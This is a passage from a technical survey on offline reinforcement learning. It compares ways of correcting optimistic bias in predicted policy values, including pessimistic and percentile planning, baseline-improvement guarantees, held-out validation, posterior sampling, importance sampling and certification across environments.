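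For online bandits, where the agent keeps collecting data, some methods adapt and do nearly as well as possible on each problem separately. Xiao and colleagues prove that no method can do this from a fixed record. They consider two mirror-image problems, with action 1 better in the first and action 2 better in the second. A planner biased towards the better action in one problem makes far fewer mistakes on that problem than an unbiased planner, but no single planner can come close to that performance on both.

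They conclude that any method that is optimal in one environment has arbitrarily larger regret than the best method in another. This result concerns the ratio of the two regrets, which can be large even when both are negligible. In their construction, with at least 100 trials of each action, the unbiased planner has many times the regret of the planner with the right bias, yet it picks the wrong action in fewer than one dataset in a million. The result rules out a method that is best in every environment, but it doesn't show that the choice of method often makes a large difference to regret.

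Which planner does better depends on how many trials the record contains for each action. Suppose there are 100 actions, the best one has 10,000 trials, and the others have one trial each. With $\delta=0.01$, Xiao and colleagues' bound on the pessimistic planner's regret is about 0.10. Their bound for the plug-in planner exceeds 4, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. If the best action instead has one trial and the others have 10,000 each, the optimistic planner's bound is about 0.10, while the pessimistic planner may choose the second-best action.

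The pessimistic planner therefore needs plenty of data on one good action. The optimistic planner needs plenty of data on every action worse than some good one, which is harder. If there are ten actions and a random five have plenty of data, the pessimistic planner has the smaller bound with probability at least 0.996. This result compares bounds rather than actual performance, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did better on about half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100%.

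However, operators do not pick actions at random. A pessimistic planner suits data from a skilled operator, who tries good actions often, while an optimistic planner suits a record of failed attempts.

Xiao and colleagues propose a criterion that favors pessimism. They divide each problem's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value once the best action is known. The pessimistic planner's ratio never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of trials. For plug-in and optimistic planners, the ratio can exceed any such limit. A large regret counts for less under this criterion when the best action has few trials, which is where pessimism does badly. The result therefore describes when pessimism is useful more than it proves that engineers should be pessimistic.

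### Protecting one policy instead of all of them

Much of an interval model's conservatism comes from assuming that every unknown probability is at its worst at the same time. Suppose a robot must pass ten gates and has passed each one in 20 out of 20 trials. The next table gives the predicted probability of passing all ten, using a flat prior for each gate. The interval model gives each gate an error rate of 0.005, for a total of 0.05.

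| Prediction | Probability of passing all ten gates |
|---|---|
| Flat-prior MAP model | 1.000 |
| Posterior mean | 0.628 |
| 5th percentile of the posterior | 0.473 |
| Interval model with 95% confidence | 0.080 |

If the robot's true probability of passing each gate is 0.95, it passes all ten with probability 0.599. The interval model's lower bound of 0.080 is valid but too loose to help an engineer decide much. The posterior puts only 5% of its probability on values below 0.473.

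A percentile objective maximises this kind of figure. For each policy, it takes the largest number $y$ for which

$$\Pr\big[V^{\pi}_{M}\ge y\mid D\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

and it chooses the policy with the largest $y$. Petrik and Russell call any number that satisfies the condition a safe return estimate. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, this guarantee still holds for the chosen policy but requires a correct prior. It no longer covers every policy at once. For a fixed true MDP, the prediction may be too high in more than a share $\delta$ of datasets.

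Engineers can set $\delta$ according to how much risk they accept. After 20 shortcut trials without a trap, the 5th percentile of the shortcut's success rate is 0.867, and a policy based on that value takes the detour. The 25th percentile is 0.936, just high enough to make the shortcut the better route.

A program can estimate the percentile for a given policy by drawing many MDPs from the posterior and computing the policy's value on each. Finding the best policy is harder. Ordinary value iteration doesn't apply, because the percentile for a whole path can't be computed from the percentiles for its steps. Petrik and Russell keep robust value iteration but shrink the sets, using their algorithm RSVF, described earlier, to fit them to the robust policy's value function.

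A simpler construction in the same paper shows how much there is to gain. The usual set for a pair with $n$ trials contains all distributions whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

The factor $2^{|S|}$ is needed because any subset of states might be the valuable ones. If the engineers knew the order of the states from best to worst, they could replace $2^{|S|}$ with $|S|$, which makes the set smaller. With 100 states, 5 actions, 1,000 trials and $\delta=0.05$, the limit falls from 0.396 to 0.166. Without knowing the order, they would need 5.7 times as many trials to get the same reduction. The smaller set loses its guarantee if the order is wrong, so it is no substitute for RSVF. Petrik and Russell use it to study the limits of such sets, even where they cannot be sure of the order.

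### Comparing policies under the same assumptions

Robust planning scores a policy by its lowest value across the candidate MDPs, even if every other policy would also do badly in the MDP where that value occurs. Minimax regret instead measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each candidate MDP, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

After 20 trials without a trap, the candidate trap probabilities range from 0 to 0.139. The detour has its largest regret, 0.070, if the shortcut never fails. The shortcut has its largest regret, 0.069, if the trap probability is 0.139. Minimax regret therefore narrowly favours the shortcut, while worst-case value clearly favours the detour. A robot that tosses a coin to pick its route has a lower maximum regret than either, about 0.035 at both extremes.

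If the true MDP is in the set, this method still guarantees that the true regret does not exceed the computed regret. But the guaranteed success rate falls from 0.93 for the detour to 0.861 for the shortcut, or about 0.895 for the coin toss. Someone who has to certify a minimum level of safety would not accept that trade.

Many organisations already have a policy in use and mainly want to avoid making things worse. Petrik and colleagues proposed in 2016 to maximise the guaranteed improvement over that baseline policy $\pi_B$:

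$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big(V^{\pi}_{P}-V^{\pi_B}_{P}\big).$$

The baseline scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true MDP is in the set, the chosen policy therefore performs at least as well as the baseline. However, the engineers give up a direct lower bound on the chosen policy's value.

The difference formula evaluates both policies under the same probabilities, which matters when both depend on the same unknown event. In an example from the paper, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a state that the engineers understand well. Both policies then pass through an uncertain state that adds either 10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst value, −9, with the baseline's best value, 10, rejects the new policy. The difference formula accepts the new policy because it earns exactly 1 more than the baseline in either case.

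This objective is hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst candidate MDP for one given policy is NP-hard. The best policy may have to randomise. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline under one candidate MDP and nothing under the other, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

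The practical algorithm from Petrik and colleagues treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exact and keeps the uncertainty for all other actions, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust MDP. The shortcut example has this form if the detour is the baseline, since the detour's success rate is known. The solution is again the detour. When the baseline's probabilities are uncertain, the strict guarantee no longer holds. Petrik and colleagues still consider the approximation reasonable because the data often come from running the baseline, so its actions have the most trials.

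They tested the algorithm on a grid model of customers using a website, averaging 40 runs. With few samples, it improved on the baseline more than the other methods did, while the plug-in policy could be considerably worse than the baseline. They also tested it on buying and selling energy with a battery, averaging only five runs. The algorithm did best in most cases, and an ordinary robust policy did about as well as the plug-in policy. A robust policy has less advantage when few transitions are uncertain. Here the physics of the battery was known, so the only uncertain transitions were those between 10 price states, instead of those for 1,000 state-action pairs.

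### Using known relations between probabilities

The methods above make intervals less conservative by changing what they guarantee. In their 2026 work on parameter learning, Schnitzer and colleagues instead keep the original guarantee for every policy and use extra knowledge to shrink the set. This requires engineers to know how the transition probabilities depend on a few unknown shared parameters, as in the Mars rover example.

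The program first computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each distinct formula in the model, pooling the counts of transitions that share a formula. Each interval limits the possible parameter values. The program then finds the smallest and largest value each formula can take while satisfying all these limits. If the formulas are linear, this takes two linear programs per formula. If they contain products of parameters, the program replaces the products with linear bounds that enclose them, which keeps the guarantee valid.

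For example, suppose the data give the interval [0.3, 0.6] for each of the two gates from earlier, which the robot passes with probabilities $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. An interval MDP predicts a success rate of $0.3\times0.3=0.09$ for passing both. But since $1-\theta$ is at most 0.6, $\theta$ is at least 0.4, and the same holds with the two swapped. Both intervals shrink to [0.4, 0.6], and the prediction rises to 0.16. This is still below the exact worst case of 0.24, because the final step treats the gates separately.

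Schnitzer and colleagues gave both methods the same 100,000 simulated trajectories and used a confidence of 99.9%. They then computed the lowest and highest values that each method's set allows for the true MDP's optimal policy. The comparison method already pools counts for transitions that share a formula, so the gains come only from the relations between different formulas.

| Benchmark | Range with pooled intervals | Range with the relations | Computing time |
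|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, smallest version | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 4.0 s and 5.7 s |
| Betting Game, largest version | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 | 25 s and 53 s |
| Engagement, smallest version | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45.0 | 5.5 s and 1.0 s |
| Mars Rover, smallest version | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | 92 s and 115 s |
| Parallel Betting, middle version | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 | 2.9 s and 6.4 s |

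The gain is clearest on the Mars Rover. With ordinary intervals, the policy's guaranteed success rate is 0. Using the relations with the same data raises it to 0.488, close to the true value of about 0.50.

One row of the published results can't be right. For the middle version of the Glider benchmark, the range is 62.3 to 20,001 with pooled intervals and 58.8 to 59.1 with the relations. The relations can only remove candidate MDPs, so the second range should lie inside the first.

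The method becomes slow when a model has many distinct formulas. The largest version of Parallel Betting has 185,209, and the program did not finish within two hours. A faster variant finds limits for each parameter separately and computes the formulas from those limits. It finished on this benchmark, but on the smallest version of Engagement it gave a range of 16.6 to 5,422, far wider than the ordinary intervals.

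These figures describe how precisely the data determine the value of a policy that engineers would not know in advance. In a second experiment, the program learned its own policy and used its current model to decide where to explore. The most precise variant, which solves a linear program for each state-action pair in every round of value iteration, reached the same guaranteed value with as little as a tenth of the trajectories that ordinary intervals needed. Each method collected its own data, as in the 2022 comparison of MAP and interval models, so part of this gain may come from better exploration.

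The guarantee depends on the relations being correct. If the rover's success rate also depended on the weather, the program could rule out the true MDP. Such an error shows up only when no parameter values fit all the intervals at once. With correct relations and 99.9% confidence, such a conflict occurs in at most one dataset in a thousand, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat it as evidence against the assumed relations and return to the ordinary intervals.

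## How to check the predicted value of a policy chosen on a model

After choosing a policy, engineers can estimate its value separately, using a different model or no model. This avoids the selection effect if the errors in the separate estimate are independent of the choice. But it requires extra data, a good prior, knowledge of how earlier operators chose their actions, or permission to run the policy.

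### Choosing on one part of the data and scoring on the other

Mannor and colleagues propose dividing the data into a calibration sample and a validation sample, then learning a model from the calibration sample and computing its optimal policy. They propose then learning a second model from the validation sample and using it to compute the value of the same policy.

The ten equally good actions each have a true success rate of 0.5 and 10 trials. When the engineers use all the trials both to choose an action and to score it, the predicted value averages 0.738. If they instead choose using only the first five trials of each action, the highest of the ten success frequencies averages 0.829, because estimates from five trials are noisier. But the chosen action's success frequency in its other five trials averages exactly 0.5, because those trials played no part in the choice and are as likely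 to be unlucky as lucky.

Holding out data for validation gives a noisier score and often a worse policy. The validation score in this example has a standard deviation of 0.22. In version A of the shortcut example, engineers with 20 trials and a flat prior pick the shortcut, which is the better route, in 74% of datasets. If they keep 10 of those trials for validation, they pick it in only 60%. When they pick it, the validation score has a standard deviation of 0.07, more than three times the difference between the two routes.

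A strong prior biases both models in the same way, and splitting the data can make this error larger. Suppose the ten actions succeed with probability 0.2 and the engineers use $\alpha_i=10$. The best estimate from all 10 trials averages 0.466. After a split, the validation score averages 10/23, or 0.435, because five trials offset the prior less than ten do. The total error falls only from 0.266 to 0.235. Using observed frequencies in the validation model would avoid the prior's bias, whatever prior the engineers used to choose the policy. Mannor and colleagues give a similar warning about models that assume a particular formula for the probabilities, since a wrong formula would affect the estimates from both samples.

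The bias from loops also remains, and it grows as the sample shrinks. The earlier process that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability 0.9 has a true value of 9.17 when $\gamma=0.99$. The average prediction is 21.1 with 20 trials, but 39.6 with only 10 trials for validation, because in 35% of samples the process never ends and the predicted value is 100. This process involves no choice of policy, so splitting the data would only make the prediction worse. With more data, the engineers can apply the formulas for the bias and spread of a fixed policy's value to the validation score.

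A split can also put all of the few trajectories that matter in the same half. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) analyses a case in which a learning algorithm finds the best policy only if a rare, high-return trajectory is in the training half, and the policy's value can be confirmed only if another is in the validation half. If the record contains three such trajectories and each is equally likely to land in either half, all three land in the same half a quarter of the time. The paper's remedy is to repeat the split many times and average the validation scores. This helps to choose a learning algorithm, but each split may produce a different policy, so the average is not the score of any one policy.

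The validation sample is independent only until someone uses it to choose a policy. In the framework of *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a program trains several candidate policies on the training data, scores each on the validation data and ranks them. This is a sensible way to pick a policy, but it inflates the winner's score again. If the engineers scored all ten equal actions on five validation trials each and reported the best score, that score would average 0.829. They would need a third sample to score the winner fairly.

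### The test on the catalogue data

Mannor and colleagues tried the split on their mail-order data, this time with optimised mailing policies. They learned a model from a random calibration sample and found its optimal policy by policy iteration. They then computed the policy's value on that model and on a model learned from the remaining data. The discount factor was 0.98, and all values are averages over states.

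With a calibration sample of about 1.6 million observations, or 1% of the data, the calibration value was too high by 6.3% of the optimal value on average. The optimal value was \$33.59 per customer, so the average error was about \$2.12. The company's historical policy was worth \$28.54, so the error was about 42% of the best possible improvement, \$5.05.

Most of the error comes from selection. With the same amount of data and the same discount factor, the average size of the bias was only 0.42% for the historical policy, which was not optimised on the sample. Optimising a policy on the sample made the bias about 15 times larger.

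In a second test, Mannor and colleagues used 20% of the data for calibration and 80% for validation, with 100 random splits for each discount factor. The table gives two averages as percentages of the optimal value: how much the calibration value exceeded the validation value, and how much the validation value fell short of the optimal value.

| Discount factor | Excess of the calibration value | Shortfall of the policy |
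|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19% | 0.64% |
| 0.9 | 1.66% | 0.84% |
| 0.95 | 1.83% | 0.96% |
| 0.98 | 1.59% | 0.87% |
| 0.996 | 0.42% | 0.38% |

The paper's note to these results gives the calibration sample as about eight million observations, but 20% of 164 million is about 33 million. Even with millions of observations, the excess is 1.59%, or about 53 cents per customer.

Scoring a policy on separate data corrects the excess in its predicted value but not its shortfall from the optimal value. Mannor and colleagues doubt that any general procedure can remove the shortfall, because it reflects information missing from the training data. Their estimate of the shortfall is probably slightly low, because they computed the optimal value partly from the data they used to score the policy.

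The validation value is still a model's prediction. Both models describe customers by the same 64 states, so if those states leave out something that affects purchases, the models can agree and both be wrong about profits. The test measures the selection effect well, but to learn what the new policy earned, the company would have had to mail the catalogues. The first test also had 99% of a huge dataset left for validation. With less data, engineers have to choose between a better policy and a more precise estimate of its value, and Mannor and colleagues suggest finding the right split by experiment.

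### Drawing many models from the posterior

Engineers who trust their prior can score a policy without setting data aside. For each state-action pair, a program draws one list of transition probabilities from the Dirichlet posterior. It can draw a gamma-distributed number with shape $\alpha_i+k_i$ for each successor state and divide each number by their total. The lists together make up one complete MDP. The program computes the fixed policy's value on this MDP, then repeats the process with new draws, perhaps 1,000 times in all. The average of the 1,000 values estimates the posterior mean of the policy's value, and the 50th lowest estimates the posterior's 5th percentile.

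For the machine that ran 100 steps without a breakdown, we can calculate what these draws would converge to under a flat prior. The true breakdown probability is again 0.01.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Flat-prior MAP model | 100 |
| Model built from the posterior mean probabilities | 50.7 |
| Posterior mean of the value | 60.1 |
| 5th percentile of the value | 25.7 |
| True value | 50.25 |

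The posterior mean of the value is higher than the value computed from the posterior mean probabilities because the process has a loop. The 5th percentile shows how uncertain the value still is after 100 steps.

If the prior is correct, the posterior mean of a policy's value is right on average, even when the policy was chosen on the same data, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. But a program that searches for the best policy on a small number of drawn MDPs will find one that suits those draws, so it should score the policy on new ones. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) uses disjoint sets of posterior draws to keep its calculations independent.

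Every draw combines the prior with the counts, so a wrong prior affects both the mean and the percentile. Suppose an action's true success rate is 0.2 and it has succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is 0.25 and the 5th percentile is 0.08. With $\alpha_i=10$, they are 0.40 and 0.26, so even the 5th percentile is above the true rate. Taking more draws would estimate these numbers more precisely but would not correct the error from the prior.

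*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) favors Bayesian methods that don't learn a model of the transitions, because errors in such a model typically compound.

The bootstrap measures uncertainty without a prior. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a program learns an MDP from the observed frequencies, simulates new datasets from it, and estimates the policy's value from each. The spread of these estimates around the policy's value on the learned MDP approximates the spread of the original estimate around its true value. Wang and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, the approximation becomes exact as the data grow.

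The bootstrap can fail completely with few data. If the model of the machine has no breakdowns, the datasets simulated from it have none either, so every bootstrap estimate is 100 and the apparent uncertainty is zero. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) guarantee correct intervals only with enough data and sufficient coverage, and they add that practical problems often don't meet these conditions.

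### Reweighting logged trajectories

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from old trajectories without learning any transition probabilities. Suppose an earlier policy $\mu$ produced $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, and trajectory $i$ earned a total reward of $G_i$. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ and $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the probabilities with which the new and old policies take action $a$ in state $s$. The estimate is

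$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability of the trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same in both and cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. The estimate is unbiased if the new policy was fixed in advance and the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take. If the new policy was chosen using the same trajectories, the estimate again tends to be too high because of selection.

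The variance comes from multiplying many ratios. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 10 steps, and the new policy always takes one particular action. A trajectory has a nonzero weight only if the old policy took the new policy's action all 10 times. This happens with probability 1/1,024, and the trajectory's weight is then 1,024. Only about 10 out of 10,000 trajectories contribute to the estimate. If the new policy succeeds with probability 0.8, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.004 for 10,000 runs of the new policy itself. At 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million contributes.

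*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses random data collection to show how wasteful importance sampling is, since such data should contain the information needed to evaluate any policy. If all the runs in the example pass through the same 10 states, the record contains about 5,000 trials of the right action in each state. A learned model can combine these trials, while importance sampling discards every trajectory that contains even one wrong action.

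Rarely tried actions cause trouble here too. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the new policy always takes it, that step alone multiplies the weight by 100. Plug-in policies often choose rarely tried actions, so they are among the hardest to check this way. Wang and colleagues add that importance sampling usually requires the old policy's action probabilities. A robot's log may contain them, but a hospital's records will not list how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment.

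### Running the policy again

The most direct check is to run the chosen policy on the true process and average the results. For $n$ independent runs with total rewards $G_1,\dots,G_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{runs}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i.$$

It is unbiased and needs no transition probabilities, prior or weights. Its variance is the variance of a single run's reward divided by $n$, so it comes from the randomness of the process alone. Hoeffding's inequality turns the average into a lower bound. If each run counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

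$$V^{\pi}_{M}\;\ge\;\hat V_{\mathrm{runs}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 runs and $\delta=0.05$, the Hoeffding margin is 0.122. If the robot reaches its goal in 93 of the 100 runs, the engineers can claim a success rate of at least 0.808 with 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound for the same result is about 0.87. The engineers would need 1,665 runs to reduce the Hoeffding margin to 0.03.

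The margin does not depend on the number of states or unknown transitions, so fresh runs have a large advantage over interval models on long tasks. In the example with ten gates, the robot passed each gate in 20 of 20 trials, but the interval model guaranteed a success rate of only 0.080 for the whole course. If those trials came from 20 complete runs of a policy fixed beforehand, all 20 runs succeeded, and the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the whole course is 0.861. This bound is higher because each run tests all ten gates together.

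The bound is valid for one policy and a number of runs fixed in advance. If engineers change the policy after a bad result, they have to start again with new runs. A run also exposes the robot, or a patient, to the policy's mistakes, so engineers often need one of the other checks before they can justify the first run.

### Certifying a policy for new environments

A policy that does well in one environment may do badly in another. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer and colleagues handle this by splitting the set of environments instead of trajectories, keeping 300 for verification in most benchmarks and 150 for the Firewire protocol.

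For each verification environment, they learned an interval MDP instead of using the true probabilities, and computed the fixed policy's worst-case value on it. The smallest of these values is the certified performance.

The drone benchmark gives four numbers, which mean different things:

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Certified performance | 0.710 | The policy's lowest worst-case success rate on the learned interval MDPs |
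| True worst sampled performance | 0.711 | Its lowest success rate on the true MDPs behind them |
| Risk bound | 0.027 | With 99% confidence, its success rate is below 0.710 in at most 2.7% of new environments |
| Observed risk | 0.003 | Its success rate was below 0.710 in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments |

The risk figures apply to environments rather than to individual flights. In an environment with a success rate of exactly 0.710, the drone still fails on 29% of its flights.

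If 301 environments are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the worst for the policy, so a new environment is worse than all 300 earlier ones with probability 1/301, or about 0.003. This matches the observed risk. The bound is higher because it must hold even when the verification environments are unusually favorable to the policy.

If the engineers knew the policy's exact success rate in all 300 environments, the risk bound would be about 0.015. But each interval MDP fails to contain the true MDP with probability up to 0.0001, so the guaranteed confidence that all 300 are correct is only 97%. To reach 99%, Schnitzer and colleagues allow for a few incorrect lower bounds, which raises the risk bound to 0.027.

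Engineers can also ignore the lowest few results, which raises both the certified performance and the risk. For the drone, ignoring the five lowest results gives a risk bound of 0.052 and an observed risk of 0.023, and ignoring the ten lowest gives a bound of 0.075 and an observed risk of 0.057.

Schnitzer and colleagues tried several learning methods, including MAP estimation, and report the best-performing policy without saying which data they used to pick it. If they used the verification environments, the guarantee would have to cover every candidate. With five candidates, dividing the error rate by five would raise the simpler bound from 0.015 to about 0.021. Correcting for the number of candidates would not help if the drone later flew in weather outside the sampled distribution.

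The verification step can also be done without interval models. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compute each environment's lower bound from fresh runs of the policy. The number of samples depends on the desired confidence and not on the size of the state space, so the method also works for robots with continuous positions and speeds. In their introductory example, an agent has to survive five steps without slipping, and the probability of slipping varies between environments. They use 250 environments with 1,000 runs in each, and these 250,000 runs are easy to do in a simulator but hard with a real robot.
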